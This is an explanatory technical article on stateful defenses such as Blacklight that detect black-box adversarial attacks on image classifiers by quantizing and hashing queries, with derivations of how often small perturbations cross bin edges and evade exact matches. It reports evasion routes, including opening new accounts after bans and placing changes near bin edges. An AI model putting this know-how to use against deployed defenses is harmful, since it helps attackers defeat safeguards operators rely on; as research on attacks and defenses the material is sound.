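# Quantization in defenses that detect similar queries, and how small perturbations avoid an exact match

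## Query-based attacks and the defenses that compare queries

A stateful defense protects a machine-learning model by storing the inputs that users submit and acting when a new input is too similar to a stored one. Researchers have built such defenses mainly for image classifiers, to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies them. An attacker who cannot look inside the model has to find the right change by trial and error, and nearly all the trials are close copies of one picture. Several defenses detect those copies by rounding pixel values to a coarse grid, which is called quantization, and then looking for exact matches among the rounded values. A match fails when a perturbation moves a value into a different grid interval, so the method's success depends on how large the perturbations are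 relative to the grid spacing.

### What an attacker can learn from outputs

Many companies run classifiers on their own servers and sell access online. A customer uploads an image and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay on the server. Computer scientists call this the black-box setting. A query-based attack searches for an adversarial example using only the model's answers to submitted inputs. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, divide these attacks by the kind of answer the service returns. The attacker receives a probability for every category in a score-based attack, but only the winning label in a decision-based attack.

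Scores are more useful to the attacker than labels because they reflect small changes to the input. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 91.3% probability of being a cat, and 91.1% after the attacker brightens a few pixels. The label is the same, but the lower score tells the attacker that the change helped. Someone with the model's weights could compute all such effects at once as the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score rises or falls as each pixel value increases. A black-box attacker has to measure the gradient by querying the model.

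### Estimating a gradient with noisy copies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with random noise. Let x be the image, a list of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P(y|x) be the score for the wrong category y that the attacker wants the model to choose. The attacker draws a list u of random numbers, one for each pixel value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After shrinking u by a small factor β, the attacker submits two images, x + βu and x − βu. The difference between the two scores shows whether the direction u raises the score of y, and by how much. After n such pairs the estimate of the gradient is

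$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y\mid x+\beta u_i)-P(y\mid x-\beta u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

The factor β is the perturbation scale, the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. Many papers write σ for it.

The formula works because a smooth function is almost linear over a short distance. The bracket is then about 2β times the slope of the score in the direction u_i, and the sum adds up the random directions, each weighted by its slope. Since the entries of u are independent and have variance 1, the average over many draws approaches the gradient. The estimate is rough when there are far fewer pairs than pixel values, but the attack still works. It moves each pixel value one small step up or down, using only the sign of the matching entry in the estimate, cuts back any value that has moved too far from the original, and repeats the process from the new image.

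Ilyas and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.05, about 13 of 255 grey levels. Their attack made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong category to 99.2% of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, with a median of 11,550 queries. They also attacked the same classifier without its scores, by sending many randomly perturbed copies of each candidate image and using how often the wanted label appeared as a substitute for the score. This version succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

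The attacker cannot simply spread the queries out, because the linear approximation breaks down when β is large. Javeri and colleagues note that the attacker then measures a version of the function smoothed by the noise. Random search, the other common method, also produces queries that are close together. The attacker adds a small random change to the current image, keeps it if the score moves the right way, and otherwise discards it and tries another, so each candidate differs from the current image by one change. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks of various kinds on an ImageNet classifier and found that the average distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between randomly paired benign images.

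Attacks need fewer queries than they did in 2018. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens, compared with thousands for decision-based attacks. Defenses that compare queries therefore have fewer to work with.

### The parts of a stateful defense

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe these defenses as a pipeline in front of the classifier. The feature extractor first turns each query into a representation used for comparison. This may be a list of numbers from a neural network or a set of short strings computed from the pixels. The query store holds the representations of earlier queries. Its capacity is finite, so the operator has to empty it occasionally or drop the oldest entries.

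Next comes the similarity test, which measures how close the new representation is to those in the store, and a threshold sets how close is too close. A query that lies beyond the threshold causes a collision: the defense judges it too similar to a stored one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, write the rule compactly. With h for the feature extractor, Q for the store and τ for the threshold, the defense flags a query x if

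$$\mathrm{sim}\big(h(x),\,h(x')\big)>\tau\quad\text{for at least one } x' \text{ in } Q .$$

One similar entry is enough to raise an alarm under this rule. Other designs average over several neighbours, which keeps a single chance resemblance from causing a false alarm but delays the first alarm.

The last part is the action. If there is no collision, the classifier answers as usual. After a collision, the operator can ban the account or reject the query, returning no classification. Wang and colleagues suggest returning the stored answer to the earlier, similar query instead, so the attacker learns nothing new. As Li and colleagues point out, a false alarm does serious harm if it leads to a ban, whereas a rejection denies a legitimate customer only one answer.

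### Detecting a query, detecting an attack, stopping an attack

The detection rate is the share of attack queries that the defense flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign queries that it flags. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false positives, because a looser threshold flags more queries of both kinds. Benign queries are sometimes near-copies of one another, and Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of stills from a surveillance camera. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million benign queries a day would flag 1,000 of them daily.

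A high detection rate is a much stronger property than the ability to notice an attack at some point. A poor defense might flag each attack query with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Over an attack of 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, so the operator almost certainly learns of the attack. But about 990 of the queries still receive answers, and an attacker with spare accounts can continue.

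A defense that only rejects flagged queries needs a detection rate close to 1 to stop the attack. If it flagged and rejected a random 98% of attack queries, the attacker would need about 50 submissions for each answer. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which uses 11,550 answers, could still finish after roughly 580,000 submissions. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce an adversarial example within the allowed number of queries and the allowed perturbation. Papers differ in their names for detection measures. Li and colleagues use "attack detection rate" for the share of whole attacks noticed before they finish, and "detection coverage" for the share of queries flagged, which Hooda and colleagues call the detection rate.

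### The detector of 2019

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, were to their knowledge the first to use the history of queries against this kind of attack. Their feature extractor is a small neural network that maps an image to an embedding of 256 numbers. They trained it to pull together the embeddings of a picture and a shifted, rotated or brightened version of it, and to push those of unrelated pictures apart, up to a set margin. Comparing pixel values directly would have been simpler, but a slight shift or rotation can greatly change the distance between them while the picture looks the same.

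The encoder was worth using instead of plain pixel distance only against attackers who disguised their queries heavily. When the attacker changed the brightness of each query by a moderate random amount, the encoder raised 264 alarms per successful attack and pixel distance raised 263. With stronger brightness changes, the encoder raised 481 and pixel distance raised 60.

The detector keeps the embeddings of each account's recent queries. It computes the mean distance from a new query's embedding to the 50 nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the mean falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and chose the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would set off an alarm if they arrived in random order. After an alarm, the operator deletes the account's stored embeddings and bans the account.

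*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies the same detector to attackers who repurpose a classifier for their own task. It gives an example with three neighbours and ten queries. The first three queries only fill the store. When the fourth arrives, the detector averages that query's distances to the first three. If the average is below the threshold, the detector raises one alarm, clears the store and starts again with the fifth query. Ten queries can therefore cause at most two alarms. With k neighbours, the detector can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries.

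In the 2019 experiments by Chen and colleagues, every attack succeeded even though the detector raised alarms at close to this maximum rate of one per 51 queries. The label-only noise attack, run with its default perturbation scale of β = 0.001 (about a quarter of a grey level), took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms on average. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture of the wanted category and moves along the border between categories towards the original, took 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms.

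Chen and colleagues still had reason to count this as protection, because the attacker loses an account with each alarm, and they assumed that opening another requires something like a valid credit card or phone number. They also said that their method does not stop attackers who build the adversarial example on their own substitute model and send no trial queries. The recent, very short attacks are another problem, because a detector that waits for 50 neighbours cannot flag an attack that ends before the fifty-first query.

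The assumption about accounts drew the sharpest criticism. Li and colleagues traced one attack in which the attacker opened a new account after every ban, and the detector stopped only 6 of 328 queries (1.8%). A more patient attacker could send 30 queries from each account and never trigger an alarm.

### Why later defenses use hashes

The obvious remedy is to keep one store for all accounts, so that it no longer matters who sends a query. But the 2019 detector would then have to search everyone's images for each new query. When Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into a single account, each new query took 12 seconds, while classification alone took 50 milliseconds. That test is a little unfair, since the detector was meant for the history of one user, but a shared store on a busy service would have to handle that many queries or more. Comparing raw pixels is even slower. With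 the larger ImageNet pictures, comparing one query with a million stored ones took 23 minutes.

Both Blacklight, which Li and colleagues proposed, and the later PIHA use hashes and a shared store. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but even a small change to the input gives an unrelated one. A computer can use the string as an address in a table and check there whether the string has occurred before, so the search takes about the same time whatever the table's size. On the store of a million CIFAR-10 queries, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per query, and the time stayed flat as the store grew. The stored hashes took up about 2 gigabytes. Hashing also hides the comparison from the attacker, who cannot work backwards from a hash to find the easiest way to change it.

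Wang and colleagues returned to learned embeddings in 2024, despite the argument for speed, and combined them with a shared store. They considered a robust feature extractor the key to reliable detection.

Comparing two hashes shows whether they are equal, but not how far apart the inputs were. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and changing one of them by a single grey level completely changes the picture's hash. Hashing the embeddings from 2019 would not help, because two near-copies produce slightly different lists of 256 numbers, and therefore different hashes.

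Some hashes tolerate small changes by design. The best known are perceptual hashes, which online services use to recognise altered copies of known pictures. Li and colleagues tried one of them, dhash, and found that it matched different pictures too often, with a false positive rate above 10% on photographs from Flickr and of 67% on video frames. Lee and colleagues regard the hashes in stateful defenses as quick approximations of a similarity measure that would take too long to compute, and they see a risk that an attacker can look for inputs that are close by the slow measure but different by the quick one. A defender who wants fast lookup thus needs a step before hashing that makes similar inputs identical, so that an attacker's noise is ignored, but preserves the differences between ordinary pictures.

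## How rounding gives similar images the same code

The simplest way to make similar inputs identical is to divide every pixel value by a fixed number and drop the remainder. Blacklight does this before it hashes anything. For a pixel value x and a bin width q, the code is

$$Q(x)=\lfloor x/q\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. This function is the quantizer. It cuts the scale of grey levels into intervals of length q, the bins, and replaces each value by the number of its bin. The code of a whole image is the list of these numbers, one for each pixel value.

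Li and colleagues set q to 50 by default. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the values 0 to 49 get code 0, the values 50 to 99 get code 1, and so on up to code 4 for 200 to 249. Because 256 is not a multiple of 50, the last code, 5, covers only six values, 250 to 255, so very bright pixels change code more easily. A pure white pixel changes code when it darkens by 6 levels, while a pure black one has to brighten by 50.

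Before dividing, Blacklight's published formula also adds a secret random offset to each value and takes the remainder after division by 255, which makes it hard for attackers to work out where the bin edges lie. The short bin then falls at a different brightness for each position in the image. Taken literally, the formula gives 0 and 255 the same code whatever the offset, because they differ by exactly 255. The examples below omit the offset.

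Li and colleagues give two reasons for rounding. It turns continuous pixel values into a small set of whole numbers that a computer can hash, and it cancels the tiny changes that many attacks make to every pixel. Rounding isn't needed to catch an attack that changes only one small patch, provided that the defense compares parts of images, because the untouched parts still match exactly.

Blacklight uses the rounded values only for comparison. If it finds no match, the classifier receives the original query. Bit-depth reduction, a different defense, rounds the classifier's input to try to remove the attacker's perturbation. Rounding only for comparison doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it also leaves the perturbation intact, so an attacker whose query avoids a match gets the classifier's output for the exact image submitted.

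Some authors round to the nearest grid point instead of rounding down. Hooda and colleagues do so in a simplified model with a bin width of 1, where the code is ⌊x + 0.5⌋. For a general bin width the formula is

$$Q_{\text{near}}(x)=\left\lfloor \frac{x}{q}+\frac12\right\rfloor .$$

For matching, rounding to the nearest multiple of q instead of rounding down changes only the position of the edges. With q = 50, they move to 25, 75, 125, 175 and 225, so the values 49 and 50 now share a code, and 24 and 25 no longer do. Rounding to the nearest multiple would also make an image rebuilt from its codes more accurate, with an error of at most 25 levels instead of nearly 50.

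### A row of eight pixels

The table below applies the round-down quantizer with q = 50 to a row of eight pixels and to three other rows.

| Row | Grey levels | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 49, 63, 97, 120, 151, 188, 230 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Noisy copy | 15, 47, 67, 92, 121, 153, 185, 236 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Copy with one change | 12, 50, 63, 97, 120, 151, 188, 230 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
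| Different row | 45, 3, 98, 55, 148, 198, 152, 203 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |

Every pixel in the noisy copy has changed, by up to 6 levels, but the code is the same, so the hashes match, as the defender wants.

The third row is closer to the original than the noisy copy. Only its second pixel has changed, from 49 to 50, and nobody could see the difference. But 49 is the last level of one bin and 50 is the first level of the next, so the row's code no longer exactly matches the original's, and the defense lets an attacker's near-copy through.

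The last row shows the opposite error. Its values differ from the original's by 37 levels on average and by as much as 47. The original brightens steadily from left to right, while this row jumps up and down. The two rows still have the same code because each value lies in the same bin as its counterpart. Values in a single bin can differ by up to 49 levels, so 1 and 49 share a code although they are 48 levels apart. If enough pixels of two unrelated pictures fall in the same bins, the defense flags a benign query.

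### Why a shared code is not a distance

Both errors would remain wherever the bin edges were placed. A defender may well regard grey levels 30 and 60 as different even though both are close to 45, but if each has the same code as 45, they have the same code as each other. If every pair of neighbouring grey levels shared a code, 0 would match 1, 1 would match 2, and so on up to 255, so black and white would have the same code. Any code that separates black from white must therefore separate at least one pair of neighbours.

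The difference between two codes is only a rough guide to the difference between the values. If the codes of x and y differ by k, and k is at least 1, then

$$(k-1)\,q<|x-y|<(k+1)\,q .$$

When q = 50, two pixel values in neighbouring bins can differ by anywhere from 1 to 99 levels. A defender could still treat neighbouring codes as near-matches. Hashing the codes prevents this, because the hashes of neighbouring codes are no more alike than those of any other two codes.

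Rounding treats two values as close if they fall in the same bin. Lee and colleagues warned that attackers can exploit such approximations, and they define the weakness formally. Let D be the intended distance and D̃ its fast approximation. A pair of inputs is an (ε, δ)-adversarial example on the metric if they are at most ε apart under D and at least δ apart under D̃. For a single pixel value, let D be the difference in grey levels, and let D̃ be 0 for equal codes and 1 for unequal ones. The values 49 and 50 fall in different bins, so they have the smallest possible nonzero distance under D and the largest possible distance under D̃. Lee and colleagues call an approximation robust if it is hard to construct pairs with a large gap between the two measures. Plain rounding of a single value does badly on this test, because anyone who knows where a bin edge is can pick the values on either side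 of it.

### Flat stretches and jumps

A graph of the quantizer looks like a staircase. The output is constant inside a bin and jumps by 1 at its edge. The usual way to say that a function preserves similarity is to bound the change in its output by the change in its input, from both sides. In their general analysis, Hooda and colleagues assume a feature extractor H with two positive constants, K_L and K_U, such that for all inputs x₁ and x₂

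$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\;\le\;\lVert H(x_1)-H(x_2)\rVert\;\le\;K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert .$$

The right-hand inequality ensures that similar images have similar features. The left-hand one ensures that different images have different features.

The quantizer satisfies neither bound. The upper bound fails because the inputs 50 and 50 − t, for a very small t, differ by t while their codes differ by 1. K_U would therefore have to be at least 1/t, which is 1,000 for t = 0.001 and grows without limit as t shrinks. The lower bound fails because the inputs 1 and 49 differ by 48 but have the same code, so K_L can only be 0.

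The first half of the argument applies only if grey levels can be fractional, as when an experimenter adds noise of a quarter of a level and passes the numbers straight to the classifier. If a service accepts only whole levels, the smallest possible change is 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. This bound is weak because it is 50 times the quantizer's average slope of one code step per 50 levels. The lower bound fails whether or not fractional levels are allowed.

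These facts limit how far the general theory applies to Blacklight. Hooda and colleagues use the two constants to derive a ceiling on the detection rate at a given false positive rate, and the ceiling rises with the ratio K_U/K_L. The ratio has no finite value for a plain quantizer, and the ceiling approaches 100% as the ratio grows, so it places no useful limit on detection. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that the extractors of Blacklight and PIHA are not continuous and estimate the constants by experiment instead. They paired 10,000 images with copies containing noise of scale β = 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels), then divided the distance between each pair's features by the distance between its images. On ImageNet the ratios were more spread out for PIHA than for Blacklight. They interpreted this as a sign of a larger K_U/K_L, and PIHA had the higher detection rates in the matching test.

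The agreement is suggestive, but the estimate is hard to interpret. The output jumps by a fixed amount at an edge, so halving the distance between two inputs on either side doubles the ratio of output change to input distance. The measured spread therefore depends on the experimenters' choice of noise as well as on the extractor.

### In what sense the codes are perceptual

Many defenses use quantization to provide what Hooda and colleagues call perceptual similarity, which means that pictures that look alike should have similar features. Rounding does this for small changes in brightness. People hardly notice a change of two or three grey levels, and rounding removes most such changes from the code. Unlike the neural encoder of 2019, the quantizer applies the same arithmetic to each number separately, without information about what the numbers depict. Li and colleagues also use it on sentences,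 after replacing each word with a list of numbers.

Codes do not always reflect how similar two images look. Lettering in grey level 101 on a background of 149 is legible, but every pixel has code 2, so the image has the same code as the blank background. Two blank walls, one at level 149 and the other at 150, look identical but differ in the code of every pixel. Slightly brightening a whole picture can also change some of its codes. Adding 10 levels to each pixel of the original row in the table changes two of its eight codes.

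Movement is a bigger problem. If the same row moves one place to the right, with the first pixel repeated to fill the gap, its code becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, and four of the eight positions differ from the original. Cropping and rotation also put different pixel values at each position. Quantization cannot correct for these changes because it rounds values without moving them. Defenses recover some of the lost matches by comparing short stretches of pixels wherever they occur.

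How much of this is a fault depends on the kind of similarity the defender has in mind. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often test hashing methods on shifted and cropped images, which suggests that the intended measure of similarity allows for such changes. Their own measure is the smallest distance between any small patch of one image and any patch of the other. Li and colleagues wanted a narrower measure that would not match two photographs of the same object or two frames of the same video.

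This narrow notion of similarity keeps false alarms down on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues collected 80,000 Flickr pictures for each of 20 search words, removed exact duplicates and sent the rest to Blacklight. It flagged 0.37% on average, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". On more than half a million frames from videos of celebrities, it flagged 1.74%, a far lower rate than dhash's. These figures are for the complete defense, which flags a query only if many of its hashes match, so rounding accounts for only part of the low rates.

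Lee and colleagues got a much worse result with stills from surveillance-style cameras. Their benign queries were 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 of these stills, and Blacklight's default settings gave average false positive rates of 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet. They attribute most of the false alarms to the stills. The CIFAR-10 rate fits this explanation well, since the stills made up 29% of the benign queries. Stills from one camera share most of their background, and background pixels that hardly change get the same codes from frame to frame. In the celebrity videos, both the people and the cameras probably moved more.

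### Choosing the bin width

The wider the bin, the more a pixel value can change without changing its code. A value near the middle of a 50-level bin can move about 25 levels in either direction, compared with about 5 in a 10-level bin. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues kept every pixel within about 13 levels of the original, so two of its queries could differ by up to 26 levels at one pixel, about half the width of Blacklight's default bin.

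The cost is that unrelated values share codes more often. Suppose someone draws two grey levels at random, with all 256 levels equally likely. They share a code if they fall in the same bin, and the probability of this is the sum of the squares of the bins' shares of the scale. For q = 50 there are five bins of 50 levels and one of 6, so the probability is

$$5\left(\frac{50}{256}\right)^2+\left(\frac{6}{256}\right)^2\approx 0.19 .$$

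The same calculation for other widths gives the last column below.

| Bin width q | Number of bins | Levels in the last bin | Chance that two random levels share a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 26 | 6 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 19.1% |
| 80 | 4 | 16 | 29.7% |
| 100 | 3 | 56 | 35.3% |

At q = 50, two independent values share a code about one time in five, but the defense needs many codes to agree. If 20 values in each of two pictures were all independent, the chance that all 20 codes agreed would be 0.19^20, or about 4 in a quadrillion.

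Neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent and tend to have similar values. In the extreme case, each picture contributes a flat patch, with one grey level repeated 20 times. The two patches then match whenever their grey levels share a bin, so the probability of a match returns to 19%. Skies, walls and dark backgrounds are therefore much more likely to cause false matches than detailed textures. Li and colleagues had this problem with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on black. Narrower bins would not have helped, because black pixels share a code at every bin width. Li and colleagues instead lengthened the stretches that Blacklight compares from 20 pixel values to 50, which makes a stretch less likely to contain only background.

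Li and colleagues also varied the bin width, q, while leaving Blacklight's other settings at their defaults. Blacklight flagged far fewer attack queries at q = 1, which amounts to no rounding. The share rose quickly up to q = 50 and then levelled off for every attack except the Boundary Attack. The false positive rate rose to more than 0.1% as q approached 100. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, the overlap between the hashes of attack queries rose rapidly towards 100% with larger q, while the overlap between benign queries stayed low. On these data, the default of 50 is a sensible choice because it gets nearly all of the benefit before the false positive rate rises.

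The choice of bin width depends on the benign queries used for tuning. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight on data that included their camera stills, the search produced a smaller bin width. The average false positive rate fell to zero on both collections, but the average detection rate fell from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet. For their own detector, which also uses a form of rounding, a similar search produced q = 80. They could accept the extra false matches because a second test then checks whether the classifier's scores for the matching queries show a trend over time, as they do when an attacker is making progress.

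## The chance that noise moves one value into another bin

Blacklight's default bins are 50 grey levels wide, while the noise in many attacks has a scale of a few levels or less, so a pixel value should stay in its bin most of the time. How often it does depends on where in the bin it starts.

Suppose a pixel value lies on an endless grid of bins of width q, at a distance a from the lower edge of its bin and q − a from the upper edge. The attacker adds normally distributed noise of scale β, measured in grey levels like q. The value changes code if the noise lowers it by more than a or raises it by at least q − a.

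The chance of each event comes from the function Φ, which gives the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z:

$$\Phi(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{z}e^{-s^2/2}\,ds .$$

For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The bell curve is symmetric, so 1 − Φ(z) is both the chance of exceeding z and the chance of falling below −z. The probability that the value crosses into another bin is therefore

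$$p(a)=\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{a}{\beta}\Big)\Big]+\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{q-a}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

with one bracket for the lower edge and one for the upper. Only ratios of lengths appear in the formula. Noise of 5 levels on a 50-level bin has the same effect as noise of 1 level on a 10-level bin.

### From the centre of a bin to its edge

At the centre a equals q/2, the two brackets are equal, and the crossing probability is

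$$p_{\text{centre}}=2-2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{q}{2\beta}\Big).$$

With q = 50 and β = 5, the noise has to exceed five standard deviations, which happens about 6 times in 10 million. Hooda and colleagues use this formula with q = 1. They put the value at the centre because a crossing is least likely there and they wanted an upper limit on the detection rate. They also assume that ordinary images cluster around the centres of bins, which they describe as a best case for the defense, although nothing makes the pixels of a photograph do that.

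At the lower edge a is 0, and the formula gives

$$p_{\text{edge}}=\frac12+\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{q}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the noise carries the value past the far edge of its bin. It is below one in a million when β is a fifth of q, so the crossing probability is about one half. Weaker noise leaves the crossing probability at about one half, because even the smallest downward movement changes the code.

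Between these extremes, the probability drops quickly with distance from the edge. With q = 50 and β = 5, a value crosses the edge 42% of the time when it is 1 level away, 16% at 5 levels, 2.3% at 10 levels, and 0.13% at 15 levels.

The row of eight pixels from the earlier example had grey levels 12, 49, 63, 97, 120, 151, 188 and 230. Under the same noise, 49 and 151 each change code 42% of the time, 97 changes 27% of the time, and the other five each change less than 1% of the time. In the noisy copy of that row, the three pixels most likely to change all happened to move away from their nearest bin edges, so the row's code stayed the same.

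### Averaging over positions

A defender who knows nothing about where values lie in their bins might assume that every position is equally likely. The crossing probability is then the average of p(a) over the bin. The two brackets have the same average, since one is the mirror image of the other, so

$$p_{\text{unif}}=\frac{2}{q}\int_0^q\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{a}{\beta}\Big)\Big]da=\frac{2\beta}{q}\int_0^{q/\beta}\big[1-\Phi(s)\big]\,ds .$$

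Integration by parts gives, for any upper limit T,

$$\int_0^{T}\big[1-\Phi(s)\big]ds=T\big[1-\Phi(T)\big]+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(1-e^{-T^2/2}\Big).$$

Setting T = q/β and multiplying by 2β/q produces the formula for the uniform case:

$$p_{\text{unif}}=2\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{q}{\beta}\Big)\Big]+\frac{2\beta}{q\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(1-e^{-q^2/2\beta^2}\Big).$$

When β is small compared with q, the first term and the exponential are negligible. What remains is 2β/(q√(2π)), or about 0.80 β/q.

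| β/q | β in grey levels when q = 50 | Crossing probability at the centre | Crossing probability, uniform position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^−545 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 10^−23 | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.7 × 10^−7 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.2% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 31.7% | 39.0% |

The approximation 0.80 β/q is accurate to the last digit shown in every row except the bottom one, where it gives 39.9% instead of 39.0%.

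As the noise shrinks, the centre column collapses while the uniform column falls only in proportion. Halving β/q from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the uniform figure by 2 and the centre figure by nearly 40 quadrillion. A value at the centre can leave its bin only through an unusually large draw of noise, and such draws become rare extremely fast. For small β the standard approximation to the tail of the bell curve gives

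$$p_{\text{centre}}\approx\frac{4\beta}{q\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-q^2/8\beta^2}.$$

Halving β multiplies the exponent by four, from −12.5 to −50 in this example.

In the uniform case, about 98% of crossings come from values within 2β of a bin edge. These strips take up 4β/q of the bin. Values in them cross roughly one time in five, whatever β is, because the strips' width is proportional to β. Weaker noise reduces crossings by narrowing the strips so that fewer values fall inside them, not by lowering the crossing rate within them.

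A defender who calculates the risk for a value at the centre of a bin will underestimate it. At β = 0.5 grey levels, the centre formula gives a risk of practically zero, but about one value in 125 moves into another bin.

### A shift of known size

An attacker may also change a value by a definite amount t instead of adding random noise. Suppose that t is positive and no larger than q. The value leaves its bin if it starts within t of the upper edge. That strip takes up a share t/q of the bin. A downward shift gives the same result at the lower edge, so for a uniform position

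$$P(\text{crossing})=\frac{|t|}{q}\qquad\text{for } |t|\le q .$$

A shift larger than the bin width q always moves the value into another bin. For a change of one grey level and q = 50, the probability is 1/50, or 2%, because only the top one of the 50 levels in a bin leaves it when the value rises by 1. Brightening the row of eight pixels by 10 levels should change a fifth of its codes on average, and it changed two of the eight.

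The rule leads to the noise formula. When random shifts rarely exceed q, the chance of crossing into another bin is about the mean size of the shift divided by q. For normal noise the mean size is β√(2/π), or 0.80β, which gives 0.80 β/q. The same method works for other noise distributions. If the attacker draws each change uniformly from −6 to +6 levels, the mean size is 3 and the value crosses 6% of the time.

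A stateful defense stores attack queries as well as the original, so comparisons between two attack queries also matter. When positions are uniform, the chance that two values have different codes for a given q depends only on the difference between them. Two independent noisy copies of one image differ by noise of scale √2 β, so the probability that a value's code differs between them is 1.13 β/q. In the gradient estimate of Ilyas and colleagues, the paired queries x + βu and x − βu differ by twice the noise, so the probability is 1.60 β/q. For β = 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55 grey levels, and q = 50, the chance that a value's code differs is 4.1% between a noisy copy and the original, 5.8% between two independent copies and 8.1% between paired queries.

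### The same formulas in locality-sensitive hashing

Computer scientists derived the uniform formula long before anyone used rounding to detect attacks. They wanted to search large collections for items similar to a given one without comparing it with every item. Locality-sensitive hashing does this by choosing a hash function at random from a family in which close items are more likely to share a hash than distant ones. Formally, items within r₁ of each other share a hash with probability at least p₁, and items more than r₂ apart share one with probability at most p₂, where r₁ < r₂ and p₁ > p₂.

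A grid with a random offset satisfies this definition for single grey levels. When q = 50, the shift rule implies that values at most 5 levels apart share a bin at least 90% of the time, and values more than 40 levels apart do so less than 20% of the time.

Datar, Immorlica and colleagues (2004), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Scheme Based on p-Stable Distributions*, extended the idea to long lists of numbers. Their hash of a list v is

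$$h(v)=\Big\lfloor\frac{a\cdot v+b}{r}\Big\rfloor .$$

Here a is a list of weights drawn independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a · v is the weighted sum of the entries of v, r is the bin width, and b is an offset drawn evenly from 0 to r. If two lists are a Euclidean distance c apart, the difference between their weighted sums is normal with standard deviation c. Each difference between entries contributes its square to the variance, and the squares add up to c². Datar and colleagues then average the shift rule over all possible differences and obtain the collision probability

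$$1-2\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{r}{c}\Big)-\frac{2c}{r\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(1-e^{-r^2/2c^2}\Big).$$

Replacing r by q and c by β and subtracting the result from 1 gives the crossing probability for the uniform case.

The mathematics is the same, but the source of randomness differs. In a search, the items are fixed and the operator draws the hash function at random, so the probabilities hold for every pair of items. With a fixed, known grid, they hold only on average over pixel positions, and not for values that an attacker has picked next to a bin edge.

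Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, use the shift rule to build measures of similarity. On a randomly shifted grid of width δ, two numbers x and y share a bin with probability

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{|x-y|}{\delta}\Big).$$

For a fixed bin width, the match probability is a triangular function of x − y that peaks at zero. Drawing the width at random as well averages triangles of different widths, and a suitable distribution of widths gives a match probability of exp(−|x − y|). *On Bochner's and Polya's Characterizations of Positive-Definite Kernels* (2016) extends the construction to any distribution of widths.

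Rahimi and Recht could not produce a bell curve in this way, because its top is rounded and every mixture of hats has a pointed one. A defender would prefer the rounded top, since the match probability would then stay close to 1 for small perturbations and fall off for larger ones. On a randomly shifted grid, with fixed or random widths, the match probability of a single value falls most steeply at zero difference, so the smallest perturbations give the most evasion per grey level.

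Noise is more likely to move a value into another bin if the value is near an edge than if it is near the centre, but averaging over offsets hides this difference. Lv, Josephson and colleagues (2007) use it to speed up searches in *Multi-Probe LSH*. If the search value is at distance x from an edge, they estimate the chance that a close neighbour is in the bin beyond it as exp(−Cx²), where C depends on how close the neighbour is. The estimate is crude at the edge itself, where it gives 1 instead of one half, but they use it only to decide which other bins to search first. On collections of 1.3 million web images and 2.6 million spoken words, they found over 90% of the nearest neighbours with 14 to 18 times fewer hash tables than the basic method.

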